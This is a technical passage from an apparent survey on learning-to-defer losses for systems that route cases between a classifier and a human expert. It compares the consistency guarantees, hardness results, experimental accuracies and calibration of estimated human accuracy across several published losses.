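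Mozannar and Sontag also prove that their loss, with logarithms to base 2, is an upper bound on the system loss. When the system makes an error, some other action has at least as large a share as the true label, so p_y is at most one half and −log p_y is at least 1. The bound is not much use by itself, because the location of the surrogate's minimum matters, not its value. If the model and the expert are both certain to be right, the best shares are one half each and the surrogate loss is 2, although the system makes no errors.

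### A plausible loss that is not consistent

A more obvious approach is to keep the form of the system loss and make each part of it smooth. Mozannar and Sontag do this in a "mixture of experts" loss, which extends the approach of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels:

w_0(x) · (−log q_y) + w_1(x) · 1{m ≠ y}

Here w_0(x) and w_1(x) are the weights that the rejector gives to the model and the expert, and they add up to 1. The term q_y is the share that the classifier gives to the true label, among the K real labels only. The system defers when w_1(x) is larger than w_0(x).

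This loss is not Bayes consistent. Whatever the weights are, the best classifier has q_y = η_y(x), and its average cross-entropy is then the entropy of the label, −Σ_y η_y(x) · log η_y(x). The rejector that minimises the loss therefore compares this entropy with the expert's chance of an error, whereas the optimal rule compares the model's chance of an error with the expert's.

With natural logarithms, the entropy is never smaller than the model's chance of an error, so the minimiser can defer too often but never too rarely. On the hospital's routine films, the model has a 0.04 chance of an error and the radiologist 0.10, but the system defers because the entropy is 0.17, which is above the radiologist's 0.10. It also defers on the other two groups, so its accuracy is the same as the radiologist's, 0.835.

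*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that another mixture-of-experts loss is inconsistent, using a problem with one input, two labels and an expert who is always right. The inconsistency does not come from weighting the two parties' losses. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, weight losses in the same way but replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which is made of straight-line pieces. At its minimum, the average hinge loss is a fixed multiple of the classifier's chance of an error, so the comparison is correct. They prove that their loss is Bayes consistent for systems that choose among several models, with no human expert. They also warn that it can be harder to optimise than a version based on logarithms.

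### Why the mixture loss never deferred

In practice the mixture loss failed in the opposite way, by deferring too little. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10 with their simulated expert, who is always right on the first k of the ten classes and guesses on the others. For every k from 1 to 7, the system almost never deferred, and its accuracy stayed at 90.40%. With k = 7, the system trained with their own loss reached 96.49%.

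The cause was overfitting. The network eventually fitted every training image, so its cross-entropy on those images went to zero. The expert's loss, which also used a logarithm in this version, stayed at about 0 on images the expert got right and about 2.3 on the others. The expert could therefore at best match the classifier on the training images, so the rejector learned to keep every image for the classifier. The classifier was still wrong on about 10% of new images, but the training loss did not reflect these errors. With k = 8 or 9, the system deferred more than half of the images midway through training and none by the end.

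Mozannar and Sontag present this as evidence that consistency matters, but it seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest. The failure came from comparing a memorised training loss with an expert's real loss, which could also happen with a consistent loss. Their synthetic experiment also suggests this. Its linear models could not memorise the data, and the mixture loss was only 2.01 percentage points behind their own loss (95% interval 0.14 to 4.06) and ahead of comparing separately trained confidences.

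Their own loss partly protects against memorising. On a training image that the expert gets right, the loss is lowest when the network assigns probability one half to the true label and one half to deferring, and it grows without limit as the probability of deferring approaches zero. Even a network that fits every training image must therefore learn which of them the expert gets right.

### A test with human annotators

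CIFAR10H contains about fifty crowdworkers' answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing one answer at random from those recorded for each image. This simulated expert was right 95.22% of the time overall, about 91% on cats and 98% on horses.

They used half of these images for training and half for testing, over ten random splits. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had true labels but no annotators' answers, so they trained a model on the 5,000 training images with answers to predict whether the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions for the other 50,000. Then they trained the classifier and rejector on all 55,000 training images with their loss. In a two-step variant, they trained on the 50,000 images first and then learned deferral from the 5,000.

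| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Model's accuracy on kept images | Expert's accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss, predicted expert errors | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |
| Softmax loss, two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Compared confidences | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

Comparing confidences did no better than the simulated annotator alone. The softmax loss removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, but it did so by sending 48% of the images to the human instead of 21%. If each deferral carried a penalty of more than about 0.043 errors, comparing confidences would have given the lower system loss, at least without retraining either system.

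The difference between the methods in this experiment comes from how well they learn from a limited dataset. The experiment doesn't test Bayes consistency either, because comparing separately trained confidences is also consistent.

### Other losses and other costs

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive the same loss in a way that generalises more easily. Let A(x) be the system's action and c the cost of deferring on a given case. For a single expert, they rewrite the system loss as

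1{A(x) ≠ y} + (1 − c) · 1{A(x) ≠ ⊥} − (1 − c)

One can check this by going through the possible actions. The expression equals 0 if the system gives the true label, 1 if it gives a wrong label, and c if it defers. The last term does not depend on the action, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors, one with y as the correct answer and the other with ⊥ as the correct answer. We can therefore replace each of them with any suitable classification loss ℓ:

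ℓ(x, y) + (1 − c) · ℓ(x, ⊥)

If ℓ is cross-entropy and c = 1{m ≠ y}, this is Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Mao and colleagues prove that a consistency bound for ℓ in ordinary classification carries over to the deferral loss, and they add one term per expert when there are several. The one-vs-all loss, which treats each label and deferral as separate yes-or-no questions, is also Bayes-consistent.

The cost c can include a fee for the expert's time. The average weight on deferring is then a(x) minus the fee, so the minimiser defers when a(x) − max_y η_y(x) is at least the fee, as it should. But the bounds require c to be at most 1, and adding a fee to the cost of an error pushes c above 1. With a fee of 0.1, deferral would have a weight of −0.1 on a case that the expert gets wrong, and the training loss on that case would fall without limit as p_⊥ approached zero.

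Mao and colleagues (2024) suggest normalising the costs, which avoids this. Mozannar and Sontag's general form avoids it automatically because it measures every weight from the largest cost. In the same case, the true label has weight 1.1, each wrong label 0.1 and deferral 0. The wrong labels have a small positive weight because a wrong answer without the cost of deferral is better than a wrong answer with it.

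The choice of ℓ also affects how strong the guarantee is. For cross-entropy and one expert, Mao and colleagues proved in 2023 that the system loss exceeds its optimum by at most 2√2 times the square root of the surrogate's excess. To guarantee a system loss within 0.01 of the best, the surrogate must be within about 0.0000125 of its minimum. For mean absolute error, where the loss for a correct answer with share p is 1 − p, their bound is the number of labels times the surrogate's excess. With ten labels, an excess of 0.001 is enough for the same guarantee.

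The loss with the better bound can still be much harder to train. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that the gradient of a loss similar to mean absolute error nearly vanishes when the network gives the correct actions very small shares, so the network learns very little from the cases it gets most wrong. In tests on CIFAR-10 with eight or more simulated experts, a classifier trained with this loss was right on about 10% of images, no better than guessing.

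### Limits of the guarantee

Bayes consistency concerns the minimum of the average loss over all possible cases, and real training sets can be a poor guide to where that minimum is. The rejector has to learn where the expert goes wrong, and a good expert makes few mistakes to learn from. In the CIFAR10H experiment, an expert with 95.22% accuracy made only about 240 errors on the 5,000 training images with human answers. Accordingly, Mozannar and Sontag's bound on learning from a finite sample has a term that depends on the number of expert errors in the data rather than the number of cases. In systems made up only of models, Liu and colleagues found that the classifiers levelled off early in training, while the router that chooses among them needed much more labelled data.

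Consistency also doesn't determine how training reaches the minimum. The softmax loss has two logarithmic terms when the expert is right and only one when the expert is wrong, so cases the expert gets right have twice the weight in the gradient. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* points out that these cases tend to be easy, so training can concentrate on them at the expense of cases near the boundary between keeping and deferring.

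Finally, the guarantee assumes that the classifier and the rejector can be any functions. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result from ordinary two-label classification in which the classifier has to be a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). If even the best line makes some errors, minimising a convex surrogate can lead to a line with an arbitrarily high error rate.

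## Guarantees when the model class is limited

A Bayes-consistent loss can fail in a restricted model class even when some classifier and rejector in the class make no errors. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013) showed the same problem in ordinary classification, using data that linear functions can separate perfectly. Minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over linear functions still left some errors, while minimising a loss that is not Bayes-consistent left none. The paper calls the property that explains this difference realizable consistency. In learning to defer, a surrogate loss has this property for a model class if, whenever some classifier and rejector in the class make no system error, minimising the loss within the class finds such a pair.

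### A linear example

Suppose the input is a single number x, the labels are A and B, and the cases fall into three groups of equal size. The scores for A, B and deferring must each be a straight line in x. Scores of 0 for A, x − 0.5 for B and 2x − 2 for deferring give the right action in every group, so a perfect pair exists. The last three columns of the table show the shares that Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss approaches at its minimum over straight-line scores.

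| x | True label | Expert | Share of A | Share of B | Share of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | B | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | A | Right | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

At x = 1 the system answers A, so it is wrong on a third of all cases. This happens because of the group at x = 2. The expert handles that group perfectly, but the softmax loss still includes −log p_A there, so training raises A's score. The difference between the scores of A and B is a straight line, so it cannot favour A at 0, B at 1 and A again at 2. The loss is lowest when the system prefers A by two to one everywhere. The average loss is then 1.10, while every perfect pair has an average loss of at least 1.15.

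In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar and colleagues use a similar conflict to prove that the softmax loss is not realizable-consistent. In their example, two regions have the same label, one with 37.5% of the cases and one with 12.5%, and the expert is right only on the larger one. The model class allows a high score for this label in just one region. The softmax loss is lower when the score is high in the larger region, even though the expert is already right there and the smaller region needs the classifier.

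The failure depends on the model class as well as the loss. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) shows that, in ordinary classification, choosing better scoring functions can sometimes fix it. In the example above, adding an x² term to each score would fix it.

### Why perfect pairs are hard to find

When a straight line can separate two labels perfectly, linear programming finds such a line quickly. Mozannar and colleagues prove that deferral has no similar guarantee unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge range of problems that researchers believe are hard. If NP ≠ RP, then even when some linear classifier and linear rejector make no system error, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate of 1/2 − ε, for any fixed ε above zero, although guessing at random between two labels already gives an error rate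 of 1/2.

The proof starts from the problem of finding two unknown lines from labelled cases, which is known to be hard. A case has label 1 if it lies on the positive side of both lines, and label 0 otherwise. Suppose an expert always answers 0. If the rejector defers every case on the negative side of the second line, the expert is right on all of them. On the positive side, the label depends only on the first line, which can serve as the classifier. This classifier and rejector together make no errors, and any pair with low system error gives two lines with the same low error on the original problem. An efficient algorithm for deferral would therefore solve the original problem.

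This theorem is a worst-case result and only covers algorithms that must return linear functions. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) explains that the original problem remains NP-hard if the algorithm may return an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces (a halfspace is one side of a line, or of its equivalent in higher dimensions). When the algorithm may return any function, the hardness results the paper describes need many more than two halfspaces and rest on other assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a neural network would fail on the same data.

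### Solving small problems exactly

For small datasets, Mozannar and colleagues minimise the number of system errors directly, with a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case i, the variable r_i is 1 if the system defers, and t_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The system's errors add up to

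Σ_i [ (1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · 1{m_i ≠ y_i} ]

The product (1 − r_i) · t_i is not linear, but because both variables are 0 or 1, it equals max(0, t_i − r_i). A new variable φ_i with the constraints φ_i ≥ 0 and φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i can replace it, since the solver makes φ_i as small as these constraints allow. Further constraints set r_i and t_i according to which side of each line the case falls on, assuming that no case lies too close to either line. One can also limit deferrals or require equal error rates for two groups of people, since both constraints are linear in these variables.

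With n training cases, the program has 2n variables that must be 0 or 1, and its running time grows quickly with n. On 1,000 synthetic cases with noisy labels, its error rate was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the softmax loss, the best of the earlier methods. The lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. Because the program can overfit, Mozannar and colleagues advise careful regularisation. They recommend the program when data are limited and linear models are suitable.

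### RealizableSurrogate

For larger problems they propose a loss called RealizableSurrogate:

−2 · log( p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥ )

This loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, it depends only on the sum of the two shares, so the network can either predict the label or defer, and doing both has no added benefit, whereas it does with the softmax loss.

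The loss is realizable-consistent for any class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all the scores by a constant gives another member of the class. Linear functions and common neural networks satisfy this. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is at least 1 whenever the system makes an error. If the expert is also wrong, the true label's share is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 2. If the expert is right but the model keeps the case and gives a wrong label, that label's share is at least as large as p_y and p_⊥, so these two add up to at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 1.17. Multiplying the scores of a perfect pair by a growing constant brings the share of the right action towards 1 on every case, so the loss approaches zero. A minimiser must therefore have zero loss, and so it makes no errors. In the linear example, multiplying the perfect scores by 10 lowers the average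 loss to 0.026.

Unlike the softmax loss, RealizableSurrogate is not convex in all the scores together, so gradient descent could get stuck. The hardness theorem makes a drawback of this kind unavoidable, because if minimizing a convex loss always found a perfect linear pair, the hard problem could be solved efficiently. Mozannar and colleagues nonetheless found that gradient descent reached zero training error on their synthetic data whenever a perfect pair existed.

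The table shows some of the results from a comparison of the loss with earlier methods, on synthetic data and on real data with human answers. The results are system accuracy in percent, and the last column is for a confidence rule with a tuned threshold.

| Data | Realizable-Surrogate | Softmax loss | Mixture of experts | Compared confidences | Model's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
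| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 99.2 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Synthetic, noisy | 87.9 | 82.8 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted images | 75.5 | 70.7 | 60.4 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

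The synthetic results fit the theory well. The mixture-of-experts loss, which is also realizable-consistent, did best when a perfect pair of classifier and rejector existed. It was far behind on noisy data, where realizable consistency gives no guarantee.

The advantage mostly disappears on the real data. RealizableSurrogate was the most accurate method on three of the nine real tasks in the full benchmark, while the rule based only on the model's confidence was the most accurate on four. RealizableSurrogate's largest gain over the softmax loss was 4.8 points, on the most distorted images. Training there adjusted only the last layer of the network, which makes the model class linear in the network's features. But the confidence rule did just as well on those images, and the test set had only about 240 of them.

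The benchmark also doesn't cleanly test the guarantee. Minimising RealizableSurrogate can produce a classifier that performs poorly on the cases it defers, so Mozannar and colleagues added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, in a proportion tuned on held-out data. The mixed loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

### Can one loss have both kinds of consistency?

The softmax loss is Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent, while the mixture-of-experts loss is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether RealizableSurrogate is Bayes-consistent, and they left open whether any loss has both properties.

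Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) approach the question by rewriting the system loss. If A(x) is the system's action and c is the cost of deferring, the system loss on a case equals

c · 1{A(x) ≠ y} + (1 − c) · 1{A(x) ≠ y and A(x) ≠ ⊥}

This is 0 for the true label, 1 for a wrong label and c for deferring. Either the true label or deferring makes the second term zero, so its smooth version should depend on the sum of their shares. This leads to a family of losses

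c · Ψ(p_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(p_y + p_⊥)

where Ψ is a function that never increases as the share grows. With Ψ(t) = −log t and c = 1{m ≠ y}, the result is RealizableSurrogate without the factor 2. Two other choices are Ψ(t) = (1 − t^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and Ψ(t) = 1 − t, which corresponds to the mean absolute error. All three are realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling, because Ψ(t) approaches zero as t approaches 1 and Ψ(2/3) is positive.

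Mao, Mohri and Zhong also state that all three are Bayes-consistent when the only cost of deferring is the expert's errors. Liu and colleagues repeat the claim for RealizableSurrogate, but a short calculation contradicts it. Suppose that at some input x, label A has probability 0.65 and label B has 0.35, and that the expert is right with probability 0.7 whichever label is true. The system should defer, but RealizableSurrogate is minimized at shares of about 0.44 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.37 for deferring, so the system answers A.

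The theorem treats the expert's answer as a fixed function of x, which it is not in this example. But the problem remains if the expert always answers A at this x. The average loss then depends on p_A and p_⊥ only through their sum, and it is lowest whenever p_B = 0.35 and the other two add up to 0.65. If those two are equal, each is 0.325, so the system answers B and is wrong 65% of the time instead of 35%. The losses with q between 0 and 1 can fail in the same way when the label probabilities are closer, for example at 0.55 and 0.45 with q = 0.7.

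The mean absolute error does have both properties, so the answer to the open question is still yes. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss on a case simplifies to

1 − p_y − (1 − c) · p_⊥

This is the expected system loss if the system draws its action at random according to the shares. Averaged over the cases at x, each label's share has weight η_y(x), and the share of deferring has weight one minus the average cost. The average loss is linear in the shares, so it is smallest when the action with the largest weight, which is the optimal action, gets the entire share. The argument does not require c to be the expert's error, so it also covers a fee for the expert's time, provided one rescales the costs to lie between 0 and 1.

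### Bounds at finite surrogate error

Both kinds of consistency describe what happens at the minimum of the surrogate, which training rarely reaches exactly. An H-consistency bound is a consistency bound for a model class H. It limits the system loss even before that point, and it measures each loss from the best that the class can reach:

system excess + M_sys ≤ Γ( surrogate excess + M_sur )

Here Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Each M is a "minimizability gap", the lowest average loss that a single member of the class can reach minus the average loss if one could choose the best member separately for each x. When the class contains all functions, the gaps vanish, so any such bound implies Bayes consistency.

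For the mean absolute error with K labels, Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that Γ(t) = (K + 1) · t. When the gaps are zero, this holds because the chosen action has the largest of K + 1 shares, so its share is at least 1/(K + 1). If that action is worse than the best one by ε, the surrogate is therefore at least ε/(K + 1) above its minimum.

In ordinary classification with a loss such as cross-entropy, the surrogate's minimizability gap vanishes when the class is closed under scaling and contains a perfect classifier, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out that this implication does not hold with deferral. The softmax loss has an H-consistency bound, but minimizing it can miss a perfect pair. In the linear example, its minimizability gap is 0.64, so the bound from the previous section, 2√2 times the square root of the gap, allows a system loss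 of up to 2.26. This bound is uninformative because the system loss in that example cannot exceed 1.

The square root in such bounds can also make them looser than necessary. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) show in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that the bound moves closer to a linear one if the best action is usually better than the next best by a clear margin. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) adapts these bounds to imbalanced data, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adapts them to systems that learn as cases arrive.

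### Does the guarantee matter for neural networks?

The mean absolute error has the strongest guarantees, but it is the hardest loss to train with because its gradients are tiny on the worst mistakes. Values of q between 0 and 1 give larger gradients than the mean absolute error but lack its full guarantee. The softmax loss is convex in the scores and easy to minimise, but minimising it over a small model class can miss a perfect pair in that class.

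In experiments with neural networks, the choice of loss has made little difference to accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on CIFAR10H, running each three times. The softmax loss reached 96.27%, RealizableSurrogate 96.63%, the version with q = 0.7 96.80%, and the mean absolute error 96.57%, with standard deviations of up to 0.55 points. On hate speech and COMPAS, the best and worst losses were also less than one point apart.

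Mao and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with larger image datasets and two simulated experts, each reliable on 30% of the classes. Training with their realizable-consistent loss gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the better of two earlier losses on each of four datasets.

The losses differed much more in how many cases they deferred. On photographs of house numbers, the 2025 loss left only 27% of the images to the classifier, compared with 65% and 79% for the earlier losses, with almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR10H the difference was reversed, and the classifier kept 77% of the images with q = 0.7 or the mean absolute error, and 64% with the softmax loss. Deferring an extra 13% of images without a clear gain in accuracy would matter if the expert's time is expensive.

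Accuracy probably changes so little because a large network gains little from specialising, and because real labels and experts are noisy, so a perfect pair rarely exists. Realizable consistency matters most for linear models and other small model classes, when the cases divide into some that the model can learn and others that the expert gets right.

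## Estimating how often the human is right

A deferral system can assign every case correctly and still be wrong about how reliable the human is. Suppose the model has a 0.70 chance of being right about a film and the radiologist has a 0.85 chance. A system that puts the radiologist's chance at 0.99 correctly defers, but anyone who reads that estimate will think the diagnosis is nearly certain. Accurate estimates also matter when deferring carries a fee, because the right decision then depends on how far the radiologist's accuracy exceeds the model's. And if both are likely to be wrong about a film, the hospital might want a second radiologist to read it.

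The losses in the last two sections are designed only to produce good decisions, and many experiments evaluate nothing else. For example, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that hand cases to busy human experts, and it evaluates learning by regret (the extra loss compared with the best rule) rather than by the accuracy of the estimated probabilities.

### Calibration of expert accuracy

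Let â(x) be the system's estimate of the expert accuracy a(x). The estimate is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(M = Y | â(x) = c) = c

If the system gives the radiologist a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 films, the radiologist should be right on about 70 of them. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, were the first to study whether deferral systems meet this standard. They measured departures from it by the expected calibration error:

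ECE = E[ |P(M = Y | â(x)) − â(x)| ]

To compute the calibration error, one sorts the test cases into bins by the estimated probability that the expert is right. One then compares the average estimate in each bin with the share of cases the expert got right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. An error of 5% means the estimates are off by five percentage points on average.

### Impossible estimates from the softmax loss

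At the minimum of the softmax loss, the share of deferring is a(x)/(1 + a(x)). Solving for a(x) gives the estimate

â(x) = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥)

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so p_⊥ cannot exceed 1/2 at the minimum of the loss. But a real network can output any p_⊥ between 0 and 1, and whenever p_⊥ is above 1/2, the estimated accuracy is above 1.

This is compatible with Bayes consistency, which only concerns the minimum. Verma and Nalisnick give the example of an expert who is always right and a model that can only guess between two labels. The best shares are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferring. Shares close to 0 for each label and 1 for deferring lead to the same decision and seem to fit the situation better. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends up near such values.

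The formula also magnifies small errors in the share the network assigns to deferring. If the radiologist's accuracy is 0.90, that share should be about 0.474. If it is 0.02 too high, the estimated accuracy is 0.975, and if it is 0.03 too high, the estimate is above 1.

Verma and Nalisnick tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but they still overstate the accuracy of an expert who was right at most 75% of the time. The calibration error after rounding was 7.58%.

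In another test, the simulated expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on three. The rounded estimate had an error of only 3.32%, probably because rounding values above 1 down to 1 does no harm where the expert is always right. Using p_⊥ itself as the estimate also avoids values above 1, but gave an error of 37.15%. Better training would hardly have reduced this error, because even at the minimum of the loss, p_⊥ is 0.5 on the 70% of images where the true accuracy is 1, which alone gives an error of 35%.

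### The one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative asks K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: one for each label, and one about whether the expert is right. Each score g passes through the function s(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. In its usual form, the loss on a case with true label y and expert answer m is

−log s(g_y) − Σ_{j ≠ y} log(1 − s(g_j)) − 1{m = y} · log s(g_⊥) − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − s(g_⊥))

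where the sum runs over the other K − 1 labels. The last two terms are the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no event. Averaged over the cases at x, they are lowest when s(g_⊥) = a(x), so the network's output is a direct estimate of expert accuracy. In the same way, s(g_y) settles at η_y(x) for each label. The system defers when g_⊥ is at least as large as every label's score, which at the minimum is the optimal rule.

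This loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01% in the first CIFAR-10 test and from 3.32% to 1.68% in the second. In tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions, the system was about as accurate as with the softmax loss, or more accurate.

The drawback is that the probabilities for separate labels need not sum to one. A network might give pneumonia a probability of 0.7 and no pneumonia a probability of 0.5. Verma and Nalisnick therefore use only the probability of the most likely label, which is all the deferral rule needs. But a doctor cannot get a full list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities from this loss. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others.

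Verma and Nalisnick ran a more realistic test on images of skin lesions. The simulated expert was a neural network that received information about the patient as well as the image, and it was right 74% of the time. They compared the distribution of estimated risks of expert error with the distribution of true risks, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be shifted to turn it into the other. The distance was 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 for the softmax loss. A small distance is encouraging, but a system could match the overall distribution and still assign the high risks to the wrong images.

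### An asymmetric softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the unbounded estimates of expert accuracy come from the symmetry of the loss, not from the softmax function. A symmetric loss treats deferring exactly like another label. The class probabilities add up to 1, and expert accuracy, a(x), is an additional number between 0 and 1, so the quantities to estimate add up to 1 + a(x). The loss divides them all by 1 + a(x) to make them add up to 1, and reversing the division produces the unbounded estimate. Cao and colleagues prove that every symmetric loss of this type has the same problem, and that any bounded estimate from such a loss is the unbounded one with its impossible values replaced.

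Extending an ordinary one-vs-all loss symmetrically to deferral causes the same problem. Each correct expert answer then counts once for deferring and once against it, so s(g_⊥) settles at a(x)/(1 + a(x)). Verma and Nalisnick's version omits the count against deferring when the expert is correct.

Cao and colleagues keep the softmax for the labels alone and estimate expert accuracy with a different formula:

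q_y = exp(g_y) / Σ_j exp(g_j), with j running over the K labels

q_⊥ = exp(g_⊥) / ( exp(g_⊥) + Σ_j exp(g_j) − max_j exp(g_j) )

The label probabilities add up to 1, and q_⊥ cannot exceed 1 because its denominator includes its numerator. Subtracting the largest label term from the denominator ensures that q_⊥ is larger than every label's probability exactly when g_⊥ is the largest score. On the hospital's unusual films, for example, the label probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 and the radiologist's accuracy is 0.88. If the exponentials of the scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 2.2, then q_⊥ = 2.2/(2.2 + 0.3) = 0.88, which is above 0.70, so the system defers.

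The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the label plus the yes-or-no loss for whether the expert is right:

−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_⊥ − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − q_⊥)

It is Bayes-consistent, and at its minimum, q_y = η_y(x) and q_⊥ = a(x). The table shows part of Cao and colleagues' comparison. Its values are the calibration errors, in percent, of the estimated expert accuracy. Cao and colleagues rounded invalid estimates for the two symmetric losses.

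| Data and expert | Softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated, 94% right on 20 classes | 4.86 | 5.15 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100, simulated, 75% right on 60 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| Hate speech, human answers | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H, human answers | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |

The asymmetric softmax is better than the original softmax in every row, though one-vs-all is slightly better than both in the first row. But on the two datasets with human answers, the symmetric and asymmetric versions of one-vs-all are almost equally well calibrated. Symmetry allows impossible estimates, but these results suggest that it does not determine how bad the estimates are in practice. An error of 8% on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs, is still large.

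With the asymmetric softmax, the system also made fewer errors on ImageNet-16H (12.6% compared with 15.1%) and left more images to the classifier (39% compared with 26%). These results are hard to attribute to calibration, because the new loss also trains the classifier differently. The label term in this loss is the same whether or not the expert is right, so the classifier learns from every case as it would without a deferral option.

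### When a calibrated estimate leads to bad decisions

An estimate of the human's accuracy can be perfectly calibrated and still lead to worse decisions than never deferring. In an invented example, the cases fall into two groups of equal size, and the system estimates the human's accuracy as 0.80 on every case.

| | Estimated human accuracy | True human accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Decision |
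|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Classifier answers |
| Second half | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Human answers |

Suppose the human is right on 95% of the first half of cases and 65% of the second half. An estimate of 80% for every case then has zero calibration error, because the human is right on 80% of cases overall. Suppose the system also has the classifier's correct accuracy for each half, which is 85% on the first and 70% on the second. It uses the classifier on the first half, because 0.85 is above 0.80, and defers to the human on the second, because 0.70 is below 0.80. Both decisions are wrong, and the system's accuracy is (0.85 + 0.65)/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the human alone and 0.775 for the classifier alone. Deferring on the first half and using the classifier on the second would give (0.95 + 0.70)/2 = 0.825.

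Calibration guarantees that the human is right on 80% of the cases that share the estimate of 0.80. The rule defers only those on which the classifier is weak. If the human also finds these cases hard, the human's accuracy on them is lower than the estimate. The system's predicted accuracy would be (0.85 + 0.80)/2 = 0.825, but its actual accuracy would be 0.75. If the human were instead strong where the classifier is weak, with an accuracy of 0.65 on the first half and 0.95 on the second, the same estimate and decisions would give a system accuracy of 0.90.

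People and classifiers seem to find some of the same cases hard. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR10H, the annotators were two to four points less accurate on the images deferred to them than they were overall, so using their overall accuracy would have overestimated how often they were right on those images. This alone does not show that the deferrals were mistaken, because the human was still more accurate than the classifier would have been on many of these images.

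Nalisnick and colleagues give a general condition for the rule to be optimal. Suppose the system divides the cases into groups and its estimate equals the human's average accuracy within each group. Ties aside, the resulting rule is optimal if and only if no group mixes cases on which the human is better with cases on which the classifier is better. The example fails this condition because its only group contains both kinds of case.

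They recommend also giving the rejector the classifier's output, as Madras and colleagues did. The system can then learn a separate estimate of human accuracy for each level of the classifier's confidence. In the example, it would estimate human accuracy as 0.95 where the classifier's confidence is 0.85 and as 0.65 where it is 0.70, and it would reach the best split. Nalisnick and colleagues expect the extra input to matter less when the classifier and the rejector are outputs of the same network, because the two then share most of their calculations.

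This kind of calibration also rules out the worst result in the example. If the classifier's confidence is calibrated, and the estimate of human accuracy is calibrated at each confidence level, the rule picks the human or the classifier at each level, whichever is more accurate on average. The combined system is then at least as accurate as either one alone. It may still be far from optimal, because cases with the same confidence can differ in how hard they are for the human.

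Finer groups can fix this too, but they require many human answers. Estimating an accuracy of 0.80 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 250 answers for each group, so a hospital with ten groups of films would need about 2,500. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can be hard to verify even for modestly fine groups, and that as the human's skill varies in more detailed ways, the rejector has to capture more of what the human knows, until the human may be unnecessary. Grouping by x also cannot separate cases that differ only in information the system does not have.

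### Noisy estimates

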